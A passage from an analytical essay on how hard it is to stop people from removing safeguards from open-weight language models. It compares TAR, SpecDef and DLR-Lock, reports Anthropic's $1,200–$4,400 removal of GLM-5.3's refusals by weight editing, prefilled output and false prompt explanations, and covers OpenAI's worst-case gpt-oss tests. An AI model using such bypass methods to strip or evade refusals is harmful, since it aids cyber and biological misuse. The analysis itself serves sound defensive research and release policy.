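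They also attacked ten earlier defences in the same way. At the attacker's best settings, all ten failed within 20 to 126 steps, compared with 10 for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. TAR lasted 66 steps at its weakest but still held after 510 at the gentlest setting. An evaluator who tried only the gentlest setting would have thought TAR at least seven times as strong as it was.

The defence that lasted 126 steps was O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, which had withstood 10,000 steps in their own tests. The two results may not conflict, because the attack counted as successful when the model scored above 60% on the multiple-choice benchmark, and O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had scored only 50% when they stopped training it. Since the filtered model passed the unfiltered one's score within 126 steps, it probably learned a good deal about the test as well as about biology.

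### Safety without security

Rosati and colleagues then proved a limit on their own method. Under standard assumptions, a developer can raise the curvature indefinitely without changing a model's behaviour only by changing the weights, and an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training. The attacker has to train a larger model, but the computation required grows only linearly with model size.

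They measured this overhead on a model with 360 million parameters after applying SpecDef to every layer. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large as the defended one. A multiplier of one million raised this to about six times, and ten million to about ten. At ten million, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and the memory required rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, an amount many gaming graphics cards have. Treating every layer also more than doubled the size of the model that ordinary users have to load.

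Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between safety and security. In a safety setting, nobody is trying to defeat the protection, but a company might accidentally remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, or teach it unsafe shortcuts by rewarding good results. In a security setting, attackers with varying skill and money try to remove the safeguards. The researchers think slowing training can help with safety but, given their proof, cannot guarantee security. Even a defence that made attacks expensive would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state developing weapons.

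SpecDef has a serious drawback in the safety setting too, because it blocks harmless training as well as harmful training. It stops a law firm from accidentally removing a model's refusals, but also from teaching the model to draft contracts. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) try to leave more room for legitimate training. They combine sharp curvature with plateaus, which are flat regions of the landscape. They also estimate curvature with less computation, since they say the computation required had kept earlier methods from scaling. They report that their models resist training on purely harmful data and remain largely trainable for other purposes. The evidence they cite for this resistance is experimental, so it doesn't establish a minimum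 slowdown either.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Another approach relies on a difference between using a model and training it. When a model answers a question, the computer can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. During training, the computer has to keep these results or recalculate them, because it works backwards through them to find how each weight contributed to the error.

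*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes a lock, DLR-Lock, that makes this difference much larger. Each layer of a language model contains a wide block that processes one token at a time. The developer replaces each block with a chain of about 140 thin ones and trains the chain to imitate the original. The model keeps about the same number of weights and takes about as much arithmetic to run. But further training produces many more intermediate results, and the usual fine-tuning recipes work less well on the unfamiliar design.

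The researchers, who did the work at Apple, define what a guarantee would look like. Let C(original) be the cost of the cheapest way to adapt the original model to a given standard on some task, and C(locked) the same for the locked model. The lock has strength κ if

C(locked) ≥ κ × C(original)

for every task and standard. They assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works, but can't afford to train an equivalent model from scratch.

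This is close to the set amount of computation a hash function requires per guess, but the proof gives a value for κ only against an attacker who fine-tunes in the most straightforward way, and only up to an unknown constant. It doesn't cover a common memory-saving technique that avoids much of the extra storage but takes about a third more computation.

For stronger attackers, the evidence is again experimental. Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked models on encyclopedia articles and compared what each needed to reach the best result the locked model achieved. These are the costs for the locked model, as multiples of those for the unlocked one:

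| Model | Training text | Computation (lower estimate) | Processor time (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 4.8 | 6.4 | 109 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 10.0 | 13.3 | 189 |
| Their own model, 0.6 billion | 2.5 | 3.3 | 62 |
| Their own model, 1.7 billion | 3.1 | 4.2 | 48 |
| Their own model, 8 billion | 2.4 | 3.1 | 40 |

The last column overstates the slowdown for a capable attacker, because the test software ran the locked model more slowly than necessary. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that better software would speed up training less than it would speed up ordinary use, so the true figure should lie between the last two columns.

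In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 2 on a budget of under $200. Applying the ratios for the largest model would raise that budget to roughly $620 to $8,000.

The lock was less effective against harmful training in larger models. The researchers trained their own models on answers that most annotators had judged unsafe. The locked models needed 3.2 times as much text as the unlocked ones at the smallest size, but only 1.9 times as much at the largest. The test measured how well the models predicted unsafe answers written by others, not whether they then gave harmful answers themselves.

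Sakamoto and colleagues also varied the length of the chain from 142 blocks down to one, and the locked models all levelled off at about the same loss, above that of the unlocked model. Longer chains made each training step slower, but the higher loss evidently came from the unfamiliar design. I would rely less on the higher loss than on the slower steps, since people may get better at training such models.

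### What the lock costs other people

DLR-Lock slows all fine-tuning, whatever the purpose. On a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the locked models took 17 to 47 times as long as the unlocked ones to reach their best result, similar to the 17 to 39 times for unsafe answers. Even a simple task, sorting film reviews into positive and negative, took 15 to 29 times as long, although the number of training steps hardly changed. A university adapting a model to a rare language would face costs similar to an attacker's, perhaps with less money to cover them.

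Locking also worsens the model for people who only run it. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, locking lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 73.0% to 58.1%, a bigger drop than TAR's average. The 1.7-billion version fell from 55.4% to 48.5%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the losses to training the replacement blocks too little and on different text from Qwen3's original training data. When they locked their own models using the text those models had been trained on, scores fell by at most 1.7 points on the tests where the models did clearly better than chance. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU, so the results don't show whether using the original text also preserves academic knowledge.

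How much locking slows a model in use depends partly on document length. With specially written software, the locked 8-billion-parameter model took 22% longer to process long documents of about 32,000 tokens, but more than twice as long to process short ones of about 1,000. A chain of 17 blocks reduced the delay to between 2% and 9%, but it also slowed training less.

### Paying once

An attacker can also undo the lock and then fine-tune the model as usual. In Sakamoto and colleagues' tests on the smallest Qwen3, this took about 50 times as much computation as one of their fine-tuning runs on the unlocked model, and slightly more than applying the lock. An attacker without the developer's training text made slower progress. The researchers describe the figure as a lower bound because the recovered model was still improving when they stopped. But they tried only one method on one model, and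 somebody else may find a method that needs less computation.

Someone who wants a single modified model has little reason to spend that much, but it may well be worthwhile for someone who plans many modifications or wants to publish an unlocked copy. Everyone who downloads that copy can then fine-tune it at roughly the original cost.

Sakamoto and colleagues didn't test attackers who only partly unlock the model, but they expect the effort required to fall between fine-tuning the locked model and unlocking it completely. They also tested a less demanding form of fine-tuning that leaves most weights fixed. On the locked model, it was faster than ordinary fine-tuning but gave a worse result, and it was still much slower than fine-tuning the unlocked model.

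DLR-Lock, like a memory-hard hash, uses memory as the obstacle. In one respect it favours the defender more, because running a locked model takes little extra memory, whereas a login server has to fill as much memory as a password thief does for each password it checks. But the thief has to compute the hash exactly as the website did, since an approximate hash matches nothing. An attacker with a model's weights can alter the memory-intensive part, and a model that behaves approximately like the original is good enough. The thief also has to repeat the work for every guess and, because of salts, for every account.

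The two defences also differ in how much protection a higher setting adds. Doubling the running time of an ideal memory-hard function makes each guess four times as expensive. With SpecDef, increasing the multiplier a hundredfold meant the attacker had to train a model about ten times the size of the defended one, up from about four times. The developer can increase the multiplier at almost no expense, so even this small gain might be worthwhile, but it falls far short of a fixed price per attack.

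## GLM-5.3 and the price of removing refusals in 2026

Researchers have tried most of these defences on models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, and have usually measured attacks in training steps. GLM-5.3 is much larger, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and there is a dollar figure for removing its refusals. Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) announced the model on 14 August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later.

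Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. The analysis concludes that Z.ai released a model with strong hacking abilities "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the analysis and reports how much Anthropic spent on removing the refusals. Vonk usually argues for running models on one's own machine.

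### What GLM-5.3 can do

Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. By Vonk's account, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (code that uses a bug to attack the program) in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking abilities, did so in 56. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

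On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero, as did Claude Opus 4.6.

One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer.

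Irregular, an AI security firm, ran its own simulations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

### One benchmark, two scores

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had published its own assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best US result, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, against 44.4%.

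Anthropic recorded 50 successes in 410 attempts, or only 12%. Vonk attributes the gap to scoring. Anthropic counted the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. In its assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, CAISI counts the tasks on which a model reached each milestone toward a full exploit, so a model that got halfway on every task would still score well.

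The three attempts alone make a large difference. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, a model would complete 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, of the tasks within three attempts. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model that fails to fix a hard bug once is likely to fail again. Partial credit would account for the rest.

Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with a model it had announced five months earlier, while CAISI found it four months behind the best US results. These comparisons use different rivals but put GLM-5.3 in much the same position. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a somewhat wider gap using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 behind, at 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for the later Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals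 Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The earlier results also agree. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's hacking abilities about equal to those of Opus 4.6, and these were the two models that scored zero on Anthropic's open-source tasks.

Anthropic and CAISI both tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

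### The bill

As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers changed the weights so that it refused only 2% to 12% of them. The work took about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of running time on one graphics processor) and cost roughly $4,400. The researchers estimate in a footnote that a team with experience would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

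Both figures assume about $2 per GPU hour, so the saving comes entirely from using fewer hours. The $1,200 is an estimate, not the actual cost of a second attempt, but a saving of this kind is plausible because an experienced team would presumably skip some of the trial and error. Password cracking has no close parallel, since someone who has cracked one file of bcrypt hashes has to do just as much computation for each guess on the next file.

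The smaller sum is about six times the budget Lermen and colleagues used in 2023 to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but GLM-5.3 has more than four times as many parameters. Model size could therefore account for most of the increase, so these two prices are weak evidence that refusals have become much more durable in three years.

The modified model did no worse than the original on science questions. That rules out the general collapse that CTRAP and SDD are designed to cause. It is weaker evidence about long tasks such as building an exploit, where a model has to keep many steps in order and slight damage could matter more.

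Two methods that left the weights unchanged could also get past the refusals. Anthropic's researchers tried three methods, 50 times each, on a request to attack a critical system in a simulated world. A false explanation in the prompt worked 64% of the time, writing part of the model's output for it worked 92% of the time, and changing the weights worked every time.

The first two methods cost almost nothing beyond running the model. For this request, paying $4,400 to change the weights would have produced four more successes in 50 than the better of the two cheap methods. The $1,200 or $4,400 is therefore the price of a model that complies without tricks, and misusing GLM-5.3 can cost less. If a developer had made the weights ten times as expensive to change, the two cheaper methods would still have been available.

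Fasano and colleagues write that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But only the false explanation was a fair comparison, because Anthropic's service doesn't let customers write the model's output for it or access its weights. The result is much stronger evidence for the advantages of hosting a model than for Claude's training being better than Z.ai's.

### No training steps to count

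The researchers removed the refusals by altering the weights directly instead of training the model on examples of harmful answers. People who have the weights can look for the refusal behaviour in them and weaken it.

Most of the defences described so far, from TAR to DLR-Lock, make only fine-tuning harder. A figure such as "resists 500 steps" doesn't apply to an attack that involves no training.

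Attackers can choose whichever method is cheapest, so

cost of removal = min(cost by fine-tuning, cost by direct editing, cost by any other method).

Suppose removing refusals costs $5,000 by fine-tuning and $1,200 by direct editing. If a new defence makes fine-tuning a hundred times as expensive, that method would cost $500,000, but an attacker could still use direct editing for $1,200. The developer would have paid for a defence that doesn't raise the attacker's cost, and legitimate users may have lost the ability to adapt the model. The defence might also obstruct direct editing, but its developers would have to test that separately.

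A password thief usually has no such choice of methods, although AshleyMadison's stray MD5 hashes did offer a cheaper one.

The $1,200 is probably the price of removing ordinary refusals, because press accounts of the release describe refusals and restricted access rather than tamper-resistant training. It isn't evidence that TAR or DLR-Lock would fail against direct editing.

Filtering the training data should hold up better, since direct editing adds no knowledge. But a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built would probably not have prevented GLM-5.3's extra hacking ability. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 has exactly the same base model as GLM-5.2, so that extra ability must come from later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled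 environments.

Z.ai could have kept that ability from attackers only by leaving out the training, which would have denied it to defenders too. eWeek reports that Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside the launch.

### Paying to run the model

Removing the refusals is a one-off expense, but running the model costs money for as long as somebody uses it. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 320 gigabytes, far more than a laptop's memory.

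As a rough illustration, eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each would hold the weights and leave enough memory to run the model. At $2 per GPU hour, they cost $16 an hour, $384 a day and about $11,500 for a month of continuous use. The money an experienced team would spend on removing refusals would cover only about three days on this hardware, and the amount Anthropic spent would cover eleven or twelve.

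The cost of a particular job varies a lot. Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turn a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Those prices are for a shared service. Someone running a modified copy in private has to pay for the hardware even when it is idle, so they would probably spend more.

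*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives a higher figure for a different task, turning published security fixes into working exploits. Software makers sometimes publish a fix's code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits this way for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

If a modified copy cost the same to run, an attacker would spend about $6,000 running it to get all six exploits. Paying $1,200 to remove the refusals first would raise the average cost per exploit from $1,000 to $1,200. At a hundred times that removal price, the average would be $21,000. A much higher removal price could therefore affect whether the exploits are worth the money to an attacker on this scale, if the attacker had to pay it.

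That condition had probably failed before Anthropic published its analysis. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the weights' release, around the end of August. Anyone who downloads one pays nothing for the removal and needs only the hardware to run it. The early copies may be cruder than Anthropic's, since a model labeled as having no refusals doesn't necessarily still work well. But other people had evidently attempted the removal without waiting for a published estimate of its price.

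The model's size is a more lasting obstacle to misuse than its refusals, because every user has to pay for hardware to run it. But that cost deters honest users with little money just as much as malicious ones, and Z.ai's smaller version already lowers it.

### Two weeks of safety work

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek.

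As Vonk points out, Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" leaves out this work. It also leaves out the delay. Both accounts can be true, because the refusals stopped more than 90% of clearly harmful requests from people who did nothing to get around them but did not stop people who changed the weights.

The restricted access also worked only until Z.ai published the weights, after which people outside the programme no longer needed its permission. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

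The delay could still have been useful, because defenders can use a head start to fix flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Fasano and colleagues' count. Two weeks is a short time to fix many of them, and many users install updates late. But a delay can help even if the refusals are later removed, so it is a different kind of protection from measures meant to raise the price of removing them.

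### A competitor's figures

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to them. Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk thinks this request may be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time", and warns that readers who take the report as proof that closed models are better are accepting the reasoning of a company that profits from that conclusion.

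Other companies also have money at stake. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the processors used to run such models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues for openness on less commercial grounds, saying that it prevents a few companies from concentrating power.

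Anthropic's commercial interest casts more doubt on its price for removing refusals than on its claim about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI all rank GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model they have tested for hacking. The $4,400 price comes from Anthropic alone, and a competitor would have reason to prefer a low figure. Still, the early modified copies suggest that the work wasn't very difficult, and a well-funded criminal group could afford even ten times what Anthropic spent.

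*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports another objection, from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He argues that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to detect and trace an attack, and a victim who finds an exploit may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

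## gpt-oss and Inkling, released on the assumption that safeguards will be removed

Instead of making safeguards harder to remove, a developer can assume that somebody will remove them. The developer removes them itself, measures what the altered model can do, and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, did much the same with Inkling in July 2026.

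### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. Before the release of gpt-oss-120b, these OpenAI researchers made versions of it that almost never refused and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They kept these versions private.

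The assumed attacker has strong technical skills, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps $1 million to $10 million, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Even $1 million is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. OpenAI puts the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. The attacker could afford anywhere from about a quarter of that run to more than two such runs, so the main obstacles to training a comparable model would be a lack of expertise and data.

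A modest increase in the cost of removal makes no difference to someone with a budget this large. Even $8,000, the top of the range for an attack on a model with DLR-Lock, is less than 1% of $1 million.

### No better than o3

OpenAI rates a model's biology abilities as "High" if they could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had rated its closed model o3 below that level, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the main comparison for gpt-oss. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

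On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues say the model stayed below o3, but "no better than o3" describes the biology results more accurately.

The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that the altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and that no model could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so it had no safeguard to remove. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and stopped too early.

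The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the Chinese models in the same way and so underestimated how dangerous those could become. Even so, on most of the biology tests, at least one of the Chinese models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before it was altered. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

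### What the reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't tell METR what they were.

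This gap matters because o3 was close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added a similar test based on unpublished procedures, on which o3 also scored below the experts. The judgement that gpt-oss is below High therefore depends heavily on one kind of task and on a threshold that outsiders can't see.

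METR also worked within narrow limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one deletion, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

OpenAI also did not ask the reviewers about people with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could then build on its weights for free.

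### A baseline that moves

At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and after adding them to the comparison, OpenAI found that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This was because other developers had raised the baseline, not because gpt-oss had become any safer.

Wallace and colleagues see the danger in this. If ten successive releases each made a given kind of attack 5% more damaging, every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but the total damage would rise by 63%. They advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

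Open models have since become much stronger. GLM-5.3 found previously unknown bugs in a popular browser, while gpt-oss couldn't finish a practice attack. The 2025 cybersecurity results are therefore no reason to feel reassured about models released in 2026. The harm gpt-oss itself adds has probably shrunk further, since hackers now have better open models to choose from.

Its absolute risk is less certain, because the researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools and didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. Someone with better methods may get more capability from the same weights.

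### Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) bases release on two questions. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if somebody removes its guardrails. The second is whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning that organisations can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and that researchers have developed good enough defensive tools.

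Thinking Machines tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and general misuse in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested the model, including FAR.AI for weapons-related and hacking abilities and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The model was then fine-tuned in a study to find the worst it could do. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

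Inkling's general test scores make this plausible. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and the older open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists safety scores only for the model as released. For versions with refusals suppressed, it states only a conclusion, without figures. OpenAI published scores for its altered models, so outsiders can check more of its reasoning.

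Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, even if it didn't increase them. This became a practical question two weeks later, when a smaller version offered much the same ability on less than a third of the memory. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory in its compressed form. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller version needs 180, which a single Nvidia B300 can supply, and scores 40 on a general index of ability, compared with Inkling's 41. The company reached the same verdict for both models. It had some grounds for this, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model similar in size to Inkling-Small, also scores 40.

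### Separating dangerous abilities from general ones

A release test like this becomes harder to pass as models improve, unless developers can limit the dangerous abilities while the others grow. Thinking Machines is interested in doing so by filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or by changing the model after pre-training. It treats this as an open research question because a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed, and because there may be no clear line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge.

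OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when pre-training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. The result is mildly discouraging for filtering, but it is weak evidence against stricter filters because halving some datasets still leaves plenty to learn from.

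### Releasing in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually. In Thinking Machines' scheme, a limited group first uses the model through the company's service, then the company opens it to the public and monitors use, and finally it may release the weights. Between these last two steps, the company can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's computers. This allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the company can watch for it and cut customers off.

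The early stages are supposed to produce evidence and give defenders time. Software makers can look for flaws in their products before attackers have the same model, and vetted researchers can study its internal workings. Moving to a later stage isn't automatic, and the company says it may hold a model back until defences improve. It hasn't decided what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, what should stop that move, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready.

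Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse.

The company's next model shows how short the stages can be. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model's weights would be closed at first and that the company intended to publish them the following week, after outside safety testing. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on a general index, 18 more than Inkling-Small, which was about three months old. On a test of automating office-style tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%. A week is long enough to finish a set of tests, but it gives defenders little time to act on what they learn from a model that much stronger than the last.

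Other proposals would tie release conditions to a model's capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends release tiers based on demonstrated safety, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that more advanced systems should face stricter conditions. The Transformer article also recommends that defence agencies exchange intelligence with AI safety institutes so that testers know which threats to look for.

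### Where the money goes

If the developer assumes that removal succeeds, its price drops out of the decision. What counts is

added harm = harm with the altered model available − harm without it.

The developer should publish the weights if the benefits of openness exceed this difference. When the difference is close to zero, as OpenAI judged it to be for gpt-oss, tamper resistance can prevent almost no harm, and even a defence that is easy to add may not be worth its side effects. Without one, the law firm and the university can adapt the model freely.

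The developer can then put resources into reducing the harm itself. Fixing a browser flaw stops every attack through that flaw, whichever model the attacker used and however they got past its refusals, while a defence built into one model's weights affects only attackers who would have used that model. Open weights can help with this work. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest on AI and cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The company also planned grants for safety research on its fine-tuning service.

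How well this works depends on the threat. A software company can release a fix in days, but developing a vaccine for a new pathogen or improving disease surveillance takes much longer. Defenders also need capable models to prepare, and every expansion of their access risks giving attackers access too.

### Controls on chips and companies

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes looks for protection outside the weights for a different reason. He argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on those that can.

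His evidence for this displacement is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of cybersecurity leaders in one survey suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These are cases of people evading hardware controls and workplace rules, and neither measures what happens when a developer keeps a model's weights private.

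Gomes wants four layers of control: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. New AI chips would contain a secure component that records large training runs and limits work by machines that don't report. Developers would test models before release and again after modification. An international body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system, and companies that deploy modified models commercially would be liable for the harm they cause.

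He concedes several weaknesses. Existing chips would stay in use for years without the new component, and manufacturers may not cooperate. Governments could use the controls to watch legitimate research or shut out competitors. Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they count nuclear material. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about criminals.

The first rule Gomes proposes would log only training runs above a set amount of computation. He criticises European law for relying on such thresholds, because removing safeguards takes negligible computation. His own rule would miss most removals for the same reason, unless regulators set the threshold low enough to catch a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, it might miss direct editing of the weights. Chip controls could do more to limit large-scale use of an altered model, because such use takes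 a lot of hardware.

### When the altered model is dangerous

A developer can use a worst-case test to learn what would happen if someone removed a model's safeguards, but the test doesn't prevent their removal. If the altered model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private, offer hosted access and wait for defences to catch up. That may well be the right decision, but it excludes anyone who needs to run the model on their own machines.

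It also binds only the developer who makes it. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, a test of added harm alone would allow a second one, since attackers would gain little from it. The test also can't prevent a release if the developer discovers the danger only afterward.

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if abilities keep growing at a similar pace. They write that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, and they suggest stronger defences in society against biological and cyber threats, as well as methods that stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. One of the papers they cite for these methods introduced TAR.

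## Attacker costs that a compute budget leaves out

Most published prices for removing safeguards cover only processor time. Attackers also have to do skilled work, accept any damage to the model, take on legal risk and check whether the model's dangerous answers are correct. These demands make misuse harder, although other circumstances, such as the availability of another model with weaker safeguards, make it easier.

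*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release weights, says that published costs of AI-run cyberattacks also have a gap: they cover use of the model, but not the operators' labour, access to the target or the work of obtaining processors. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, adds that users of open weights avoid the provider's fees but must pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and testing.

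### Skill and failed attempts

Failed runs use processor time, so counting that time captures part of the cost of failure. But Anthropic's $4,400 bill for GLM-5.3 covers only GPU hours, not the researchers' pay. If one engineer had worked on the model for two weeks at $100 an hour (both figures are invented), wages would have added $8,000. Nobody seems to have published the actual hours worked.

Part of the skill an attacker needs is recognising when an attempt has failed. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) found that well-known methods can stop a model from refusing without giving access to the harmful ability behind the refusals. A beginner might mistake the lack of refusals for success.

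Only the person who removes a model's safeguards needs the skill to do it. Russinovich reports that altered versions of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release, and people who download one don't need that skill. For most attackers, lack of skill is therefore an obstacle only until somebody publishes a good altered version.

### Damage to the model

Removing safeguards can also make a model worse at answering the questions it no longer refuses. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss by making Llama 3.1 70B refuse harmless questions with known answers, including school mathematics. The study then bypassed the refusals in various ways and compared the resulting accuracy with the model's original accuracy.

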